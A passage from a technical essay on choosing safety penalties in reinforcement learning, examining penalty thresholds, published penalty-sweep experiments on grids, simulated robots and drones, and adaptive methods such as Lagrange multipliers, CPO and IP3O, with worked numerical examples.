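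The formula multiplies worst-case values together, so it can give a much larger penalty than necessary. In the previous section's example, the agent chose between a short path with a 5% chance of death and a safe path of ten steps. With a step cost of 0.5, the exact threshold was 50. The rewards per step in that example run from −0.5 to 9.5, D is 10 and C is 0.05, so the Minmax penalty is about −2,000, or 40 times the threshold. A penalty that large is safe for an agent that computes its optimal policy exactly, but it may make learning difficult for an agent that has to learn its policy.

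### A claim that smaller penalties always fail

According to the second part of the theorem in *ROSARL*, if the penalty is any milder than the Minmax penalty, the optimal policy is unsafe for all task rewards. The Minmax penalty would then be the exact threshold, and anyone could tell that a published penalty was too small by comparing it with the formula.

A one-step choice is enough to test this. An agent chooses between a goal worth +1 and a hazard worth −1.5. Before the hazard's reward was changed, all task rewards lay between −1 and 1. Every episode lasts one step, so D is 1, and the agent fully controls the outcome, so C is 1. The Minmax penalty is therefore −2. A reward of −1.5 is milder than that, so the optimal policy should be unsafe, but it goes to the goal because +1 is greater than −1.5.

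The published proof assumes a safe optimal policy and claims that this leads to an expected return below R_MIN × D, which would be a contradiction because R_MIN × D is the lowest possible return. The one-step choice produces no such contradiction, because the safe policy earns 1 and the lowest possible task return is −1.

A weaker version of the claim, that with any milder penalty the optimal policy is unsafe for *some* task rewards within the range, holds in some of these examples but not all. It holds in the chain with reliable moves, where a penalty of 1.5 makes the agent go to the hazard if each step has a reward of −1, though not if each step has a reward of 0. It fails in the one-step choice, because the goal is always worth at least −1 and a hazard worth −1.5 is therefore always worse. It also fails in the example of the short and long paths, where a penalty of about 850, well below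 2,000, would be enough even for the least favourable rewards within the range. The first part of the theorem still holds, so the Minmax penalty is sufficient, but it can't be used to tell whether a smaller penalty is inadequate.

Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) return to the problem with more cautious claims in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*. In the abstract, they describe a rule that sets the penalty during training to the difference between the agent's highest and lowest estimates of state value. They support the rule with experiments and do not claim an exact bound there.

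### When some risk is unavoidable

The result that larger penalties do no harm depends on zero risk being possible. Massiani and colleagues prove it only for moves with deterministic outcomes. They expect it to extend to disturbances that the agent can always counteract, and penalties to harm performance where no policy is certain to stay safe.

A delivery robot with three routes illustrates the damage. Before any penalty, the main road returns 9 points per trip on average, with a 5% risk of an accident. The side road returns 6, with a 1% risk. A remote track returns −40, because it is so long, with a 0.9% risk. The robot switches from the main road to the side road once the penalty exceeds 75, and most designers would be content to stop there. But above 46,000 it takes the track, giving up 46 points on every trip to avoid one accident per thousand trips. With more routes there would be more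 switches, each to a lower risk, with no limit on how much return the robot gives up.

If the robot can also refuse the delivery for a return of 0, it does so at any penalty above 600. The option to refuse makes zero risk attainable, and at these penalties doing nothing is both safe and optimal. A threshold theorem does not prevent this outcome, because an agent that does nothing satisfies the theorem.

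*ROSARL* acknowledges that its penalty leads to very risk-averse policies and treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, though breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. The paper suggests scaling the penalty down for lesser harms. The theorem does not cover these scaled penalties, so a designer who uses them has to find the weights some other way.

Many real requirements set a limit on risk above zero. As the robot at the pit showed, a penalty can't single out the best policy within such a limit, and Massiani and colleagues trace the reason in a two-state example. An agent in a safe state can stay there for no reward, or take 1 point and fail. It may choose at random, so the unknown is θ, the probability of taking the point, and the calculation treats the choice as made once. The discount factor is 0.1 and the discounted risk, 0.1 × θ, must not exceed 0.01. The best permitted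 policy therefore has θ = 0.1. With a penalty of p, the agent maximises

0.1 × θ × (1 − 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the expression in brackets is positive and the agent always takes the point, while above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, the whole expression is zero for every θ, so the right policy is optimal, but so are always failing and never failing.

The example also shows a limit of *strong duality*, a theorem which guarantees that some penalty makes the best permitted policy optimal. The theorem holds here, with a penalty of 10, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy is the only optimal one, and nothing makes a learning algorithm pick it over the others. Forbidding failure altogether avoids this problem because the designer could delete every action that leaves the viability kernel. The result is an ordinary reward problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

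### Policies that stay partly random

Some algorithms favour partly random policies by adding a bonus proportional to the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the available actions. A setting called the temperature controls the size of the bonus. At any temperature above zero, the best policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones, so no finite penalty can make it completely safe.

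In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) call a policy δ-safe if, in every viable state, it gives each fatal action a probability of at most δ. They prove that, for any δ above zero, all penalties above some finite threshold make the optimal policy δ-safe and bring it as close as desired to the best policy that is forbidden to fail. The proof again relies on the fact that raising the penalty lowers the value of fatal actions without limit, while the value of safe actions can't fall below a fixed level.

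The penalty has to grow with the temperature. In a state with one safe and one fatal action, the probability of the fatal one is 1/(1 + exp(d/α)), where d is the value of the safe action minus that of the fatal one and α is the temperature. Keeping this probability at 0.1% takes a difference of 6.9α, so the required difference is proportional to the temperature. The 0.1% applies to each decision separately, so an agent that faces such a choice 1,000 times has a 63% chance of taking the fatal action at least once.

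Designers can avoid this accumulation by switching the randomness off after training, so that the agent always takes its most probable action. Massiani and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is completely safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. It may even be safer than a policy trained without the bonus. In a grid with a cliff, agents trained at a higher temperature kept further from the edge, because fewer actions are safe there. In a simulated pendulum task with a penalty of 90 for tipping past the horizontal, training at higher temperatures also kept the pendulum closer to upright and helped it withstand stronger random disturbances.

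In the cliff grid, the entropy bonus outweighed any fixed penalty when the temperature was high enough, which made the policy less safe. In some high-temperature runs with a one-legged hopping robot and a penalty of 500, the robot stood still and collected its reward for staying upright. The temperature, as well as the size of the penalty, can therefore cause inaction.

### Inputs that designers seldom have

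To use the formula for P*, a designer needs V_min, the return of the best safe policy from the worst viable state. Finding V_min means solving the safe version of the task, which the penalty was supposed to help with. The designer also needs to know which states are viable and how long the slowest failure takes. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs are often hard to obtain, and offer the formula mainly as a guide to what raises or lowers the threshold.

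The Minmax penalty is no easier to compute, because it depends on the controllability C, the smallest difference in risk between any two policies. Even the 4-by-3 grid, with nine ordinary squares and four moves in each, has 262,144 deterministic policies. In a large environment, some pair of policies will differ only in what they do at one rarely visited state, so C can be tiny, which makes the penalty huge.

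Thomas and colleagues need the least information to set the penalty: the range of rewards, the discount factor and H. In their experiments, they estimated the range from the agent's own experience and updated the penalty during training. They didn't know the true H, so they chose it by trial and error, testing 5 and 10 and keeping 10 because it worked slightly better.

Choosing a huge penalty to avoid calculating a sufficient one can cause problems when a neural network estimates the values. The theorems set no upper limit on the penalty where zero risk is possible, but they assume that the agent has found its optimal policy exactly. A neural network's estimates for safe states and for states where failure is unavoidable affect each other, so a huge penalty at the bottom of a cliff can lower the estimate for a safe path near the top. Massiani and colleagues consider it an open question whether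 any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, as it does in related numerical methods.

The formulas are more useful for predicting when a working penalty will stop working. If failures take up to 50 steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the threshold for K from 0.65 to 12. A designer who makes that change to speed up training but keeps the penalty at 5 per step loses the guarantee.

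## Experiments that vary a fixed penalty

When zero risk is possible, raising a penalty that is already large enough doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can change what an agent learns. To measure this, researchers keep the task and the algorithm fixed and train separate agents at different penalties. On some tasks, agents become gradually safer as the penalty rises. On others they abruptly stop attempting the task, and on a few no penalty produces acceptable behaviour.

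### One cliff, two routes

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* contains the classic demonstration that what an agent learns depends on the algorithm as well as the penalty. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with four rows and twelve columns and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. The agent always moves in the direction it chooses, and rewards are not discounted.

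Sutton and Barto trained one agent with Q-learning and another with Sarsa, a closely related algorithm. Each agent made 10% of its moves at random to explore. The Q-learning agent learned the shortest route, 13 moves along the edge of the cliff, while the Sarsa agent learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Both algorithms adjust their estimate of an action's value towards the reward it brought plus the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best available next action, while Sarsa uses the one the agent actually takes, even if it is random. Sarsa's estimates for the squares along the edge therefore include the falls caused by its random moves.

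On each square beside the cliff, the exploring agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off, so it falls in about a quarter of its attempts to cross. That is one fall for every three completed episodes, a loss of about 33 points per episode. The route along the top row takes only four more moves, so Sarsa collects more reward during training, although Q-learning has found the optimal policy. If exploration gradually falls to zero, both algorithms end up taking the path along the cliff edge.

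Because the moves are reliable, the edge is the optimal route whether the penalty for a fall is 100 points or a million. Raising the penalty makes both agents lose more while exploring, but this affects only Sarsa's estimates of the edge, not the route Q-learning settles on. A sweep can therefore show whether a penalty changes one algorithm's behaviour, but another may respond differently on the same task.

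### Lava on a slippery floor

The lava grid of Nangue Tasse and colleagues adds risk that remains after exploration stops. The agent starts next to the lava and has to go around a wall to reach the goal. About 25% of the time, a random move replaces the one the agent chose. If there are four possible moves, an agent that tries to step away from the lava still lands in it about 6% of the time, whatever the penalty.

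The trade-off mentioned earlier, with unsafe policies at small penalties and slow learning at large ones, appeared in Q-learning agents trained for 10,000 episodes at each penalty from 0 to 5. The results are averages over 70 runs. A short episode can mean a quick success or a quick death, and the unsafe policies also had short episodes, so episode length alone would have been misleading. The published training times are on a relative scale, so they don't show how many extra steps training takes with a penalty of 5.

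Nangue Tasse and colleagues also varied how slippery the floor was while training agents with an algorithm that sets its own penalty. A fairly small penalty was enough on a floor with no slipping. On more slippery floors the algorithm set larger penalties, but the agents still failed more often. Someone who compared the penalties without knowing that the floors differed might conclude that larger penalties cause failures.

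### A penalty for needing help

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), Wagener, Boots and Cheng varied a penalty on a harder task with continuous movement. A half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, earns reward for its forward speed and has to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. During training, a safety monitor checks every action. If an action looks too risky, a backup controller takes over, and the episode ends for the learning agent with a penalty. After training, the agent runs without the monitor. They trained the agent with PPO, using eight runs per setting.

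As the penalty increased, the trained agents earned lower returns but were safer. Agents with larger penalties also learned to be safe earlier in training. How large the penalty had to be depended on the monitor. With a monitor that planned 16 steps ahead, any nonzero penalty was enough to make the agents safe. With another that predicted the runner's height only one step ahead, the penalty had to be relatively large.

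Wagener and colleagues explain this by proving that if the monitor always accepts at least one action, any penalty above zero ensures that the optimal policy never triggers it. A monitor that looks one step ahead may react only when it is too late for any action to help. The agent then can't avoid the penalty, and the reward it collected on the way there may outweigh the penalty. This is the problem of doomed states again, and the monitor that looks further ahead reduces it by applying the penalty earlier.

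The same paper explains why a larger penalty can still help an agent that only needs a small one in theory. Let ε be the amount by which the learned policy's expected return falls short of the optimum, and P the penalty. The probability that the agent becomes unsafe without the monitor is then at most

risk with the monitor + ε/P

where both risks are discounted over time. If training leaves a gap of 0.1 points, a penalty of 0.1 guarantees nothing, because ε/P is 1. A penalty of 2 limits the additional risk to 5%. Learned policies are rarely optimal, so a margin above the threshold has some value. But the gain disappears if the larger penalty makes the task harder to learn and ε grows just as fast.

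### When a milder hazard needs a larger coefficient

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) reports a recent sweep in which an agent has to spread its visits as evenly as possible over a grid while staying out of four holes in the middle. Time in a hole has a cost of 50, and time anywhere else −0.001. The average cost C may not exceed zero, so the agent may spend at most about 1/50,000 of its time in holes. If C is above zero, the agent loses β × C², where β is the penalty coefficient.

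With ten runs per setting, raising the penalty coefficient β steadily reduced violations. Once β was large enough to satisfy the limit, raising it further mainly slowed training and left the quality of exploration almost unchanged. The agent needed about 2,200 training rounds with β at 0.005 and 10,000 with β at 100. In a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, β values from 10 to 200 gave average exploration scores between 787 and 826. The standard deviations exceeded 200, so there is no sign of a best value in that range.

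Wolf and colleagues then reduced the cost of a hole from 50 to 2 and found that β had to be larger to achieve similar results. The penalty formula explains why. Let x be the share of time the agent spends in holes and k the cost of a hole. If we ignore the tiny negative cost elsewhere, the penalty is βk²x². Suppose that visiting the holes a little more improves the exploration score at a rate g. The best x is then where the two effects balance:

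x = g / (2βk²)

Cutting k from 50 to 2 divides k² by 625, so β has to be 625 times as large to keep x the same. To keep the average cost kx the same instead, β has to be 25 times as large, which fits the paper's conclusion that the coefficient should vary inversely with the scale of the cost. The change also loosened the limit from one part in 50,000 to about one in 2,000. So a designer who halves a hazard's cost because it seems less serious may change both how much of it is allowed and how strongly the agent avoids it.

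The formula also explains why the results changed so smoothly. This penalty grows with the square of the excess, so a slightly larger β makes x slightly smaller. A small increase in a fixed penalty for each violation can instead make the optimal policy jump from one route to another. The agent also had little reason to stop moving, because standing still is a poor way to explore and most of the grid is safe.

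### A shallow peak for a drone

The next experiment tested a range of penalties, including one too large for the algorithm to learn from. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure eight in five seconds. The drone earned up to 1 point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the reference path. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave the permitted area and commit a violation.

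The baseline agents received a fixed penalty for every step in which they violated a safety constraint. Five agents learned with PPO at each penalty size, and each trained agent then flew from 100 starting points. Some of these tests used a safety filter, a program that replaces unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones.

| Penalty per step | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
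|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |

With the filter, the return is highest at a penalty of 0.1, but the standard deviations are about 15 points, so the peak is not very convincing. At penalties above 1, training didn't converge. At a penalty of 1, a step in violation can't earn more than zero, and with three quarters of the steps in violation the agent loses about 186 points per episode. At a penalty of 10, it would lose 1,860 points for the same behaviour, while flying well earns at most 250. This imbalance may have prevented learning, but the experiment doesn't test the cause.

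The drones also failed to learn when a violation ended the episode and there was no filter during training. If every step gives a positive reward, ending an episode early is also a penalty. A designer who sets the explicit penalty to zero may therefore still punish violations too heavily for the agent to learn.

In a second sweep, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues kept the filter active throughout training and penalized agents in proportion to the square of each correction it made. When the agents were tested with the filter, their returns stayed between 202 and 214 as the penalty weight varied from 0.1 to 100. Without the filter, agents trained at weights of 0.1 and 1 returned only 11 and 31 points, while those trained at 10 and 100 returned 211 and 202. The agents trained at the two smaller weights had learned to rely on the filter, which testing only with the filter would not have revealed.

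The best penalty also differed between two tasks for the same type of drone. In a simpler figure eight flown by a real drone, the agent trained with a penalty of 1 had a return of 312 points out of 375, compared with 264 for the agent trained without a penalty. In the simulated task, the agent trained with a penalty of 1 had the lowest return of the four.

### A sudden stop and a missing solution

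For some tasks, no penalty setting seems to produce both safety and good performance. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes three sweeps in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow, oscillate or die according to fixed rules. The agent has a task to complete and is penalized for side effects, meaning damage to patterns unrelated to the task. The article doesn't name the learning algorithm or give the number of runs per setting.

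In the pattern-removal task, the exact size of the penalty hardly mattered while it was small. Performance dropped quickly at around 0.35, and side effects fell to near zero at slightly higher penalties because the agents had given up on the task. Between these points, both performance and safety were poor.

Behaviour in that intermediate range is probably not optimal. If one agent earns less reward than another and causes no fewer side effects, it has the lower return at every penalty. So when an agent trained with a larger penalty earns less reward and causes more side effects than one trained with a smaller penalty, training must have failed to find the best policy. The sudden stop, however, could be optimal. If removing a pattern earns r points and causes s units of damage on average, it is worthwhile as long as the penalty per unit is below r/s. If this ratio is about the same for every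 pattern, they all stop being worthwhile at about the same penalty.

In the pattern-creation task, agents fill marked squares with live cells, with fragile patterns in the way. Agents could get a fairly high reward or cause little damage, but not both. Every agent in the sweep had a negative overall score, which is worse than doing nothing. This result depends partly on the scoring formula, which gives up to 75 points for the task and 25 for speed, then subtracts 200 times the side effects. An agent that completes half the task and uses all the available time gets a negative score if its side effects exceed about 0.19. The 200 is itself a penalty weight, and with a smaller one some of these agents might have scored better than doing nothing.

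The navigation sweep is more troubling because the agent had a good solution available. To reach the exit, it could walk through either a region of fragile green patterns or a region of yellow patterns that recover from small disturbances. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but it remained substantial at every setting, and no agent reliably learned to go through the yellow region. Changing the discount factor had little effect. Weights & Biases describes telling fragile patterns from robust ones as an open problem for training. A penalty gives the agent a reason to make this distinction but doesn't ensure that the agent can learn it.

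ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* trained a half-cheetah runner with PPO for a million steps and penalized it for the average torque, or turning force, in its motors. At a penalty weight of 1, the runner earned a reward of about 1,500 with an average torque of 0.39. At weights of 10 and 100, it applied no torque and stayed where it was.

If an episode has the usual 1,000 steps, the runner earns about 1.5 points per step at a torque of 0.39. The torque penalty exceeds this reward once its weight is above about 4. At a weight of 10, standing still therefore scores higher than running this way, so the agent may have learned the behavior that maximizes its reward. A more efficient gait might still have scored higher than standing still.

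The weight at which the runner stops also depends on the algorithm. In the study that ICLR Blogposts tried to reproduce, a weight of only 0.1 reduced the reward to about −0.4. The article suggests that PPO reacts less strongly because it limits how much the policy can change in one update. The two implementations also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

### The shapes side by side

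| Task | Algorithm | Runs per setting | Effect of raising the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava grid | Q-learning | 70 | fewer failures, slower learning |
| Half-cheetah, height limit | PPO | 8 | gradually safer, lower return |
| Grid with holes | policy gradient with a squared penalty | 10 | violations fall steadily, slower learning |
| Drone, simulated | PPO | 5 | shallow peak at 0.1, no convergence above 1 |
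| Half-cheetah, torque charge | PPO | not stated | runs at 1, stands still at 10 |
| SafeLife, pattern removal | not stated | not stated | sudden drop near 0.35 |
| SafeLife, pattern creation | not stated | not stated | every agent worse than doing nothing |
| SafeLife, navigation | not stated | not stated | less damage, but never safe |

The gradual results come from tasks where an agent can be a little more careful without giving up its main source of reward. A half-cheetah can change its gait slightly, and an exploring agent can spend slightly less time near the holes. A sudden stop is more likely when caution means giving up the task. A sweep with few settings can also make a gradual change look sudden. The torque experiment tested no settings between 1 and 10, so the runner may slow down gradually in that range.

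If performance falls gradually as the penalty grows, testing a few widely spaced values is enough to find a reasonable compromise. If performance drops suddenly and the chosen penalty is near that threshold, a small change to the task can move the threshold past the penalty, and an agent that used to work may do nothing. In SafeLife navigation, testing more penalties is unlikely to help, and the agent may instead need better information about the patterns or a different learning method.

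### How early failures lead to inaction

A large penalty can discourage an experienced agent as well as a beginner like the robot at the pit. Suppose an agent gets 9 points for completing a task, loses 1,000 if it falls, and gets 0 if it doesn't try. If 0.5% of attempts end in a fall, an attempt is worth about 4 points on average, so the optimal policy is to try.

A Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each return it receives. If its estimate is 9 after many successes, one fall reduces it to about −92, and the agent starts declining to make attempts. If it explores in 10% of episodes, choosing at random between the two options, it then makes an attempt only once in 20 episodes. It needs 23 successes to bring the estimate back above zero, which takes about 460 episodes. Falls happen about once in 200 attempts, so the agent spends roughly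 70% of its time doing nothing. With a penalty of 100, it needs only two successes to recover and is inactive for about 17% of the time.

If exploration decreases during training, a fall at the wrong moment can make the agent's inactivity permanent. The risk is greatest early on, when the agent falls most often. This is one argument for starting with a small penalty and raising it later, and some designers of driving rewards justify lenient collision penalties similarly.

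Several agents in the sweeps became inactive, but the sweeps don't establish whether those agents failed to learn or whether inaction was optimal. The torque penalty can make standing still the better choice, and the same may be true in SafeLife at penalties above 0.35. A simple test would be to calculate the return of an agent trained at a smaller penalty under the larger one. The inactive agent has failed to learn if this return is higher than its own, while a lower return would suggest that inaction may be optimal. Neither Weights & Biases nor ICLR Blogposts reports this comparison.

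### Noise from rare, large losses

A penalty that rarely applies makes returns noisy. If a violation happens with probability q and incurs a penalty P, the penalty lowers the average return by qP and adds q(1 − q)P² to the variance. Doubling P doubles the effect on the average but quadruples the added variance.

In the lava grid, an agent that tries to step away from the lava still enters it about 6% of the time. With a penalty of 5, this alone gives the action's results a standard deviation of about 1.2, more than the goal reward of 1. Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 smooths out much of this noise, but its estimate still fluctuates by about 0.28, nearly three times the step cost, so the agent will often misjudge which of two similar routes is shorter. With a penalty of 1, the fluctuation is about 0.06. This noise may partly explain why large penalties slowed learning in that experiment.

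The problem is worse for rare accidents. Suppose a car crashes in one episode out of 10,000, and the designer sets the penalty to 10,000 so that crashes lower the average return by 1 point. Crashes alone then give the return a standard deviation of 100 points. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about a million episodes. Without the penalty, 100 episodes would be enough if everything else contributed a standard deviation of 1 point.

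Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy in proportion to how much better or worse an action turned out than expected, so noisy returns lead to noisy updates. Wagener and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause high variance and destabilise learning. They cite an argument by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) about self-driving cars but don't measure the effect. The drones' failure to converge with penalties above 1 is consistent with it, as is the earlier finding that the A2C algorithm did much worse when all rewards were scaled up. A clean test would have to record the noise in the updates while changing only the penalty, which neither experiment did.

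The grid with holes is a partial counterexample, since learning still worked at a coefficient of 100. There the penalty depends on the average cost over a batch of episodes and disappears once the agent is within the limit. Wolf and colleagues prove that the number of updates their algorithm needs to converge grows at most roughly in proportion to 1 + β, because a larger β makes the objective more sharply curved and so requires smaller steps. The slowdown they measured was far below this bound.

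### Hazards that the network forgets

As an agent gets better at avoiding a hazard, it collects less data about that hazard. A table of values keeps its old entry for the edge of a cliff, but a neural network can overwrite what it learned about the edge while training on other states. The agent then approaches the edge again, falls, and must relearn the danger.

Lipton and colleagues found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) that their deep Q-learning agents periodically returned to catastrophic states, even in toy problems. To prevent this, they trained a second network to predict the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. They multiplied this prediction by a constant, the fear factor, and subtracted the result from the value the agent was learning to predict. Agents trained this way solved toy problems that ordinary agents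 had failed to solve, and did better on several Atari games. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that the method gives up some optimality because the agent no longer maximises the original reward.

The memory used by the original deep Q-network (DQN) illustrates how quickly a hazard can disappear from the training data. It held the last million steps, and each update used 32 of them at random. If an agent dies once in 5,000 steps, the memory contains about 200 deaths, and about one update in 160 includes one. If the agent improves to one death in a million steps, only about one update in 31,000 does. A larger penalty makes that rare update larger but no more frequent. Lipton and colleagues' experiments show that agents forget hazards, but they don't establish whether a larger penalty reduces or worsens the forgetting.

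### Clipped rewards

Some training code removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) trained DQN to play Atari games whose scores vary greatly in size. To use the same settings for every game, they replaced each positive reward with 1 and each negative reward with −1. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish rewards of different sizes.

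Clipping would remove the robot's incentive to avoid the pit. With a penalty of 50, the short route returned 6 points if the robot succeeded and −52 if it fell. After clipping, each ordinary step is worth −1, the last step through the door is worth 1, and the step into the pit is worth −1, whether the penalty is 50 or 5,000. Success and a fall on the short route then both return −2, while the safe detour returns −6, so the robot takes the short route and has no preference between the door and the pit.

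Later methods normalise the learning targets instead of clipping rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, rescaled the targets throughout training while preserving the network's existing predictions. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts are worth far more than pellets, but clipping makes their rewards equal. Without clipping, the agent learned to chase ghosts. This shows that clipping can change which behaviour an agent learns, but the experiment concerned positive rewards, and neither paper varied a safety penalty.

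Normalisation also keeps the ratios between rewards the same. Rescaling can bring the violation penalty down to a size the network can handle, but it shrinks the per-step penalty by the same factor, so the agent may have trouble learning which safe route is shorter.

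## Experiments with adaptive penalties and constraints

Rescaling rewards can make a penalty easier to learn from, but the designer still has to choose its size. In several other methods, the designer states how much harm is acceptable, or only which states are unsafe, and the algorithm derives a penalty from what happens during training. These methods have their own settings, which may not be easier to choose than a penalty.

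### Three updates of a Lagrange multiplier

Most constrained methods use a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, as the penalty per unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, training replaces it with

λ_new = max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

where C is the average cost under the current policy, d is the budget and η is a learning rate.

In the earlier example of the robot at the pit, let the budget be one fall in 20 episodes, so d = 0.05. The robot falls on 10% of its trips along the edge and never on the detour, and the detour becomes optimal at a penalty of 32. Suppose λ starts at 30, η is 100, and the robot finds its optimal policy before each update.

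| Update | λ before | Optimal route | Falls | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | edge | 10% | 30 + 100 × 0.05 = 35 |
| 2 | 35 | detour | 0% | 35 − 100 × 0.05 = 30 |
| 3 | 30 | edge | 10% | 30 + 100 × 0.05 = 35 |

The robot alternates between the routes forever. Its fall rate averages 5% over the whole run, as the budget requires, but the final policy depends on when training stops, and with that policy the robot falls either twice as often as allowed or never. A smaller learning rate doesn't prevent this. With η at 1, the multiplier stays close to 32 but the robot still switches routes, and a multiplier that starts at zero needs about 640 updates to reach 32.

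A tight budget also makes the multiplier rise faster than it can drop. If the budget allows falls in 5% of episodes, an untrained agent that falls in half of them is over budget by 0.45, while an agent that never falls is under budget by only 0.05. It therefore takes nine updates without any falls to undo one update with the untrained agent. As a result, the penalty may stay high because of early falls long after the agent has learned to walk along the edge.

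### Damping the oscillations

A neural network changes its policy gradually, so the cost takes time to respond to the multiplier. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost drops below the budget, and by then it may be far higher than necessary. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, blame this delay for the cycle of violations and excessive caution common in constrained training. One remedy is a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that also reacts to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. Zhang and colleagues object that it adds settings and often does no better than the plain update.

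Their own method builds on the *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a squared term to the penalty. The agent maximises

J − λ × (C − d) − (ρ/2) × (C − d)²

where J is the expected return and ρ sets the strength of the squared term. Once C − d is below −λ/ρ, the penalty stops changing, so the agent gains nothing from being even safer. The multiplier update stays the same, with ρ as its learning rate.

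With ρ at 1,000 and λ starting at zero, the robot's best policy takes the edge 82% of the time and falls in 8.2% of episodes. The first update raises λ to 32. The best policy then takes each route half the time and falls in exactly 5% of episodes, so λ stays at 32. Unlike any fixed penalty, the squared term makes this mixture the only optimal policy, because it penalizes each increase in the average risk more than the one before.

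Zhang and colleagues give every state its own multiplier. They argue that a single multiplier, which penalizes risk equally in every state, makes agents too cautious in safe states and too bold in dangerous ones. They store the multipliers in a neural network, which may assign a high multiplier to safe states near a hazard, or lose the multiplier for a hazard that the agent has stopped visiting. Value networks can lose what they learned about hazards in the same way. To make the multiplier network more stable, they train it to match the target value that the update formula gives for each state.

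Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge if the return and the constraint have a convex form, which few control tasks are likely to have. In eight simulated tasks, agents with ordinary multipliers oscillated strongly. PID control and a single augmented multiplier reduced the oscillations but often lowered the return, and the new method gave the best overall combination of return and safety. The researchers still chose a tolerance by hand, relaxing their strict constraint by 0.1 to keep the agents from becoming too conservative.

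Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep a single multiplier and add a correction that applies only while the agent is over budget. The total weight on the cost is then approximately

λ + α × (C − d) / s²

where s measures how strongly the cost responds to a small change in the policy, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If the agent is 10 units over budget, the correction is 2.5α when s is 2 and only 0.1α when s is 10. Where the cost responds strongly, a small push is enough and a large one would overshoot. This caution slows recovery. A simulated humanoid took about 2.3 training epochs to get back within its budget where the response was weak, and 6.2 where it was strong.

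### Limiting each update

*Constrained policy optimisation*, or CPO, applies the budget to each policy update. It searches among policies close to the current one for the update with the largest predicted gain in reward, subject to

current cost + predicted change in cost ≤ budget

An agent with a cost of 22 and a budget of 25 may therefore make any small policy change predicted to add at most 3 units of cost. The prediction is based on data collected under the current policy and is reliable only near that policy, so the change must be small.

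CPO has no penalty weight to tune, but it relies on accurate predictions. Belouadah and colleagues point out that it needs matrix calculations that take a lot of computing and that it is sensitive to approximation errors. In their tests, CPO exceeded the cost budget of 25, ending with an average cost of 33.3 on a task where a simulated car has to press buttons.

### A penalty that begins before the limit

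With many penalty methods, the agent pays nothing until it exceeds the budget. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this abrupt start destabilises training. Their algorithm, IP3O, uses a penalty that grows as the agent approaches the limit. If x is the estimated cost minus the budget, the penalty is

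η × x when x is zero or more

η × α × (exp(x/α) − 1) when x is below zero

Here η is a fixed penalty weight. Below the budget the penalty is negative, so it acts as a small bonus for keeping a margin. The bonus levels off at ηα, so an agent far below the budget gains little from becoming even safer.

The slope of this curve determines how hard training pushes the policy towards safety. With α at 0.5, the push is 14% of its full strength when the cost is 1 unit under budget and 82% when it is 0.1 units under. With α at 0.1, it is almost zero at 1 unit and 37% at 0.1 units. Despite the name "incrementally penalized" proximal policy optimisation, the penalty depends on the estimated cost rather than a timetable, and η stays fixed throughout training.

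Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O finds a solution of the constrained problem whenever η is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. The robot at the pit, whose optimal multiplier is 32, is a counterexample. With η at 64 and α at 0.01, the best policy under IP3O's objective is safe but takes the edge 43% of the time instead of the optimal 50%, because the bonus for staying below the limit is worth more than the reward the robot gives up. To avoid this loss, a designer has to set η to 32, which requires knowing the multiplier that the method was meant to replace.

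In simulated running tasks with a speed limit and a budget of 25, Hazra and colleagues found that an α of 0.5 worked best. Lowering it to 0.1 increased the reward but led to frequent violations, and raising it above 0.5 made the agents little safer. The researchers used 0.1 for navigation and 1.0 for a third set of tasks, so α needed adjusting between task families, much as a penalty would.

### Charging only trajectories that exceed the budget

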